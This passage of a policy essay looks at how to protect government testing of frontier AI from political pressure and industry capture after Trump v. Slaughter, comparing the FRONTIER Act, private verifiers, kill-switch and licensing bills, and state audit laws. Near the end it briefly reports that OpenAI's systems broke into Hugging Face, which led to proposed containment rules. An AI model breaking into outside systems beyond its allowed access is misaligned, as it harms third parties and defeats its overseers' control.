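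The most insulated part of the design is a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The Commission selects them for two-year terms, and they must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a specific risk across Europe, which gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model. Officials may still decide to do nothing, but the experts' warning would already be on record. The panel has no testing laboratory of its own, so its alerts depend on what members can learn from the AI Office or from outside work.

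Neither the British institute nor the EU body would count as independent in Koop and Hanretty's study, but the two show that legal powers and technical skill can develop separately. The British institute could quickly lose its openness if a minister wanted that, as the CDC lost its unwritten customs. The EU would need a new law to give up its powers, but it has achieved less with them so far.

### Capture by industry

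Industry, like politicians, has reasons to influence technical findings. An agency insulated from politicians still needs information, allies and future jobs for its staff, and industry can supply all three. This can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The best evidence relevant to AI testing comes from patent examiners, who are career officials in the US Commerce Department and make technical judgments about companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and those patents seemed to be of lower quality. Civil service protection didn't prevent this, because it protects against dismissal and the examiners were responding to possible job offers. AI evaluators have even better job prospects at the companies they test.

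Regulators may sometimes be independent of politicians because they depend on industry. Martino Maggetti found that regulators were more independent of politicians in countries where business and government work closely together, though he had expected the opposite. Hanretty and Koop explain that an agency with strong support from the companies it regulates may find it easier to resist ministers.

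Koop and Hanretty warn that capture is more likely for regulators of a single sector than for competition authorities, which deal with the whole economy. Frontier AI is an extreme case, with perhaps ten developers, and a tester that relies on voluntary access has to avoid angering many of them. The EU's power to demand access reduces this problem, though developers commented on drafts of the code of practice that now guides them.

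The NTSB shows that a body can work closely with companies and still discipline them. It lets manufacturers and airlines help with investigations because they know the equipment best. In 2024, after Boeing shared details of an investigation with reporters, the NTSB stopped sharing investigative information with the company.

However, capture isn't a reason to prefer political control. The FAA, which answers to a cabinet secretary, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Companies can also influence regulators through politicians, as critics of the American testing center fear they will.

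### Weak accountability

The other main objection is that voters cannot remove insulated experts, whereas a president who tolerates an error at least faces an election. No Fed official lost a job over the inflation of 2021 and 2022, although it cost households a great deal. Critics also complain that Fed officials treat almost any reform proposal as a threat to the Fed's independence.

Koop and Hanretty's results suggest that requiring more reports to politicians doesn't improve an agency's work and may harm it. But they point out that accountability also serves democratic legitimacy, so it may be worth some loss of quality. Independence and accountability were also almost unrelated across the agencies they studied, so a government can choose a high level of both.

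The objection applies more to judging risk than to measuring what a model can do. The NTSB largely answers it by publishing its evidence and leaving decisions to the FAA. An AI testing body could divide the work the same way. If its tests were classified, though, members of Congress with security clearances would have to ask the questions that reporters and crash victims' families ask the NTSB.

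## Ways to protect AI testing from politics after Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, Congress's standard way to limit a president's control over a regulator was to let the president dismiss its leaders only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for most similar agencies, but kept it for the Federal Reserve.

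### The two rulings

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed the president to fire commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts and five other Supreme Court justices sided with him. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can fire the officials who exercise it. The three dissenters thought more than a century of law and practice supported Congress's power to limit such firings.

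How far the decision reaches depends on what counts as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases itself or suing in the government's name. An agency that licensed frontier models would be using that power, so Congress almost certainly couldn't protect its heads from dismissal.

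In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5 to 4 on the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to remove her over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority upheld the Fed's for-cause protection because the Fed follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that operated independently of the president. The majority also said that "cause" must mean unfitness for the job, and that Trump owed Cook an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. According to Ballotpedia, whether he can eventually remove her depends partly on the facts.

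The Fed's exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator, which could not point to any comparable tradition.

### What the Court left open

A body that only measured AI models and published the results might fall outside the ruling. The Court noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cited a 1976 decision under which people chosen by members of Congress could investigate and report but not enforce the law.

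A testing body that could order a company to hand over a model would be using the law against a private party, which looks like executive power. Without that authority, it would depend on the company's goodwill. Congress could instead require developers to give the testers access and leave the Justice Department to sue those who refuse. The November ruling against Alvin Brown is discouraging because the National Transportation Safety Board mostly investigates and reports. But the Board can also subpoena evidence and hears pilots' appeals of license suspensions, so a purely scientific body would have a better case for independence.

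The Court also did not decide whether Congress can restrict the dismissal of "inferior officers", the constitutional term for officers who work under a higher official other than the president. The head of the testing center is probably one. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers whom a department head appoints. Before *Slaughter*, the justices described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. That might fit a chief evaluator, but not a director who manages staff and writes guidance for industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* raises the question of whether any such restrictions survive.

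Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the Slaughter opinion's broad language could also give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. If later courts accept the broad reading, every evaluator could lose the protections that Schedule Policy/Career removes only from policy posts.

### The view that the ruling changes little

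Some scholars expect the ruling to matter much less than its critics fear. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, thinks the decision was wrong but expects only a modest increase in presidential power, which a progressive president might also welcome. MacCarthy points out that presidents could already choose the chair of an independent commission, who sets its priorities. For example, the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules under Barack Obama's chair and repealed them under Trump's. Other important regulators, including the FDA, were never independent.

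Trump v. Slaughter took no protection away from American AI testers, because the agencies that test AI already answered to the president. But Congress lost the option of giving AI oversight to an independent agency. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed that an independent body license AI, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023 (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*).

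A president who can only choose the chair also has less control than one who can fire every commissioner. A commissioner from the other party couldn't control the agenda, but could vote against the chair, publish a dissent and tell Congress what the majority had ignored. An AI agency would need such a commissioner more than most agencies, because outsiders can't see its classified results. MacCarthy would still give a new digital regulator several members from both parties, partly because a president who fires too many of them may leave it without enough members to act.

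### What Congress can still require

Congress could make the head of the testing center subject to Senate confirmation. The Constitution plainly allows this, and senators could ask nominees in public whether they would release unwelcome results. But the Senate has no say over dismissals, and Susan Monarez was fired as CDC director weeks after it confirmed her. A president can also leave the job to an acting head, and the confirmation process makes vacancies longer. For a center that has struggled to keep any director, Senate confirmation could easily do more harm than good.

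A quorum rule stops a commission from acting unless enough members are in office. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Todd Phillips describes a stricter version that he and the law professor Nicholas Bednar have proposed, which requires members of both parties to be in office and able to take part. A president could still fire every member from the other party, but the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Phillips argues that the rule is constitutional because it doesn't protect anyone's job. His argument is plausible but untested, and a court might see a rule meant to discourage dismissals as an indirect limit on them.

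Supermajority rules have a similar effect. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, a requirement of four votes gives the minority a veto. If a president fires both minority members, a rule requiring four votes leaves the commission unable to act, but a rule requiring four-fifths of the members in office lets the remaining three act on their own. A president could also fill the minority seats with members of the other party who agree with him.

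Neither rule works against a president who is happy for the agency to do nothing. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump removed one commissioner and others left. If AI developers need approval before releasing a model, a commission without a quorum blocks every release, which gives the president a strong reason to restore the quorum. But if developers may release models unless the commission objects, a commission without a quorum can't stop any release. Either way, a quorum rule should apply to votes on restricting models but not to the evaluators' work, so that testing continues.

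Procedural rules are probably the safest tool legally. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules that Congress sets for how agencies do their work. The most detailed proposal for AI is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members.

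Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means, roughly, a present or impending danger that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The process has two stages:

- The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. It would last at most 45 days, and the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The company could also demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order.
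- To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to put the facts and reasons in writing. It would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could then sue, and a court could strike down an arbitrary order.

These rules would have improved on what happened to Anthropic in June, but less than one might expect. No court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Fable 5's 19 days offline would have ended before a judge considered whether the order made sense. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment only if he had already published methods for judging such risks, which accidentally gives him a reason not to publish any.

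The bill would make this process the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could do the same. A company could argue that catastrophic risk was the real reason, but it would need evidence. A company that agreed to an informal request, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, would probably never sue.

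Congress could also require the testing center to publish each evaluation within a set period, for example 60 days, and send any classified part to congressional committees. Under such a law, the White House could not lawfully have paused all the center's public reports in June. It could still classify the parts it disliked or tell the center not to test a particular model. A public list of the models tested, with dates, would at least expose the second tactic.

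The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to post their outside verifiers' reports within 30 days. Because developers would publish the reports, officials couldn't block them by silencing government staff. But developers would also decide what to redact, and they have their own reasons to hide bad results. The bill would let federal and state attorneys general challenge excessive redactions, but a Commerce Department official would settle the dispute.

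Funding is harder to protect. Congress can fund an agency for several years at once or give it a source of income outside the yearly budget, but this helps only if the agency's head is willing to use the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Early in 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter.

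In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced another Obernolte bill, which would write the testing center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to pass a separate spending law to provide the money, but a center with its own statute would be harder to abolish.

Outside advisers cost little and raise few constitutional doubts, because they only give advice. They helped the FDA keep its vaccine standard in 2020, but a hostile leader can replace them all at once, as Kennedy did at the CDC. An AI advisory panel would be better protected if a body outside the executive branch, such as the National Academies of Sciences, chose its members and officials had to hear its advice in public before a decision took effect.

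### Moving the testers elsewhere

Congress could move the testing from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees and the president can't dismiss them. The laboratories also have classified computers and weapons experts. But the Energy Department pays for most of their work, has a say in who directs them and can replace the contractors. The move would slow political pressure but not remove it. Several laboratories also work with leading AI developers, so they have something to lose from a harsh result.

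A testing body that belonged to Congress would be more independent of the president. The head of GAO, for example, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that he can't exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. A congressional tester could therefore measure models and report on them but not restrict them, which is roughly what one would want. A bipartisan bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Raphael Warnock would take a similar approach to advice on ethics by setting up a non-regulatory commission on emerging technologies in the legislative branch, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026).

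The president could respond by refusing to share classified information or by vetoing the bill to create the body. The body would also be subject to politics in Congress. In 1995 a new Republican majority defunded and closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress scientific advice for more than twenty years.

### Separating findings from decisions

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* that insulating whole agencies from politics was always partly an illusion, because commissioners who defied a president risked their careers long before anyone fired them. He proposes to "insulate the facts" instead. Technical bodies would establish what a model can do, and elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about a dangerous model.

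In Freedman's design, Congress or an agency sets the standards. The government accredits private testers, called independent verification organizations, which compete for work and report to the federal testing center. Their findings are as public as possible, so that Congress, the states and voters can act on them even if an administration ignores them. He sees no constitutional problem, because the verifiers would only measure, as financial auditors do, and the government would keep its power to compel.

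Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a more cautious case for private verifiers. He argues that they can pay more than the government and change their methods faster, and that politicians would influence them mostly when their licenses came up for review, rather than every day. In the Fable dispute, the public had to choose between the government's claims, which rested on undisclosed evidence, and the company's self-interested reply. A verifier could have offered a third account. He also expects AI to produce a few very powerful companies that may trade favors with politicians, so people who want strict regulation have as much reason to want private verifiers as people who fear overregulation. But he accepts that the government must still do its own national security reviews, and that a badly designed system of verifiers could be worse than a good public agency.

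Advocates of independent verification have interests of their own. Fathom developed the verification model and supports the FRONTIER Act. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, so its stake is mostly its reputation. Freedman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved toward independent verification. Developers would gain a predictable process, and under the FRONTIER Act they would also escape some state laws. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped develop the related idea of competing private regulators. Testing companies such as Scale AI would gain customers. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but few of these groups would lose much in the short run if verifiers were lenient.

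### How verification could fail

Developers could choose lenient verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire its own verifier, and nothing in the bill stops it from replacing a strict one. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer. If a harsh report loses it the contract for the next four years, it loses $20 million, even if the fee for that report was fixed in advance. The bill requires verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few companies meet both thresholds, so a verifier that lost one client might not find another.

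The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wilf-Townsend describes. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically underreported pollution. When auditors were assigned at random, received fixed fees from a common pool and had their work checked more closely, their reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. The FRONTIER Act includes neither random assignment nor a common pool. It would already charge large developers a fee to fund a public register, so Congress could fairly easily extend that fee to pay the verifiers too.

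The bill does have some safeguards. Verifiers would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't hide a bad one. Commerce could order a second assessment to check the first, and it would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty they faced.

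Private verifiers without security clearances couldn't use the government's classified cyber benchmark or learn about some of the threats that make a result alarming. The executive branch grants clearances and can withdraw them. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former CISA director who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances at the security company where Krebs worked. An administration could put similar pressure on a verifier without taking action against its license.

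The license is the most obvious weak point. An under secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary without a Senate vote, would grant and revoke licenses. One ground for revocation is that technology has made a verifier's methods obsolete. In AI that will nearly always be partly true, so an administration could use it against a verifier that had embarrassed a favored company. Expert panels would advise on licenses, and the verifier could presumably sue. But while the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and requires GAO to check this every year, it has no similar check on their independence from the government.

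The bill also blurs the line that Freedman wants to draw. Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a value judgment rather than a measurement, because two honest verifiers could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits are worth the danger. Giving this decision to unelected verifiers also strengthens the legal objection that Congress may not hand government power to private bodies. A cleaner bill would have verifiers assess only what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and leave officials to weigh the benefits against the risk.

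Finally, officials could ignore the findings. A favorable report on Fable 5's safeguards might not have stopped the June order. But officials would have been acting against a report that others could read, and a court could have compared the order with that report when deciding whether the order was arbitrary.

### The proposals in December 2026

The table compares the main proposals and the two state laws. The dismissal column reflects the law after *Slaughter*, regardless of any protections a bill might include.

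| Proposal | Who measures | Who decides on restricting a model | Who can dismiss whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers that Commerce licenses and developers hire | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | President can dismiss the Secretary, who can dismiss the licensing official; developers can drop verifiers | Introduced in the House in July |
| Obernolte's testing center bill | The federal testing center | No new power | The center stays under the Commerce Secretary | Cleared House Science Committee in June |
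| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Auditors inside each lab, reporting to a new agency | The new agency, which licenses training and release | President can dismiss the agency's heads | Plan announced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies report incidents | Homeland Security Department | President can dismiss the department's secretary | Unveiled in July |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers, and evaluators inside labs | The government, which could block risky training | President can dismiss the heads of whichever agency gets the power | A proposal, not a bill |
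| Illinois law | Independent auditors, once a year | Developers still decide on release | President can dismiss no one involved | Signed in July |
| Connecticut law | Verifiers that the state approves, in a pilot program | Developers still decide on release | President can dismiss no one involved | Enacted |

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*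 (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the deadlock to Trump's opposition to regulation. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the most powerful regulator. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his agency would license the training and release of models and place auditors in every frontier lab. The bill would ban models that improve themselves until safeguards exist, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. Khanna says he based it on talks with AI safety nonprofits, not on what executives wanted. After *Slaughter*, though, giving such an agency more power also gives the president more power. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in his concurring opinion whether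 Congress would have given the older agencies so much authority if it had known presidents would control them. Congress can consider the same question about an AI agency before it writes the law.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would not create an independent source of evidence about whether the department should use this power.

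In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators based inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can absorb the cost of rules more easily than new rivals can, and Anthropic would help shape any system it proposed. But after June, Anthropic also has a legitimate reason to want written rules. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by applying the heaviest duties only to the biggest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

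The states have gone furthest in practice. Wilf-Townsend reports that Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices, while Connecticut is testing a system of state-approved verifiers. The president can't fire state officials or revoke a verifier's state accreditation. States face political pressures of their own and have less access to classified information, and fifty sets of rules would burden developers. Still, states could protect a verifier from a hostile administration.

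The FRONTIER Act would give up much of this protection. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets. Connecticut's pilot might survive if it imposes no duties on developers. As a compromise, Congress could set one national standard for audits and let developers use a verifier approved by either Commerce or a qualified state. A White House that wanted to discredit a verifier would then have to persuade a state government too. But developers could look for the most lenient state, so Congress would need to set a minimum standard for accreditation and still assign verifiers at random.
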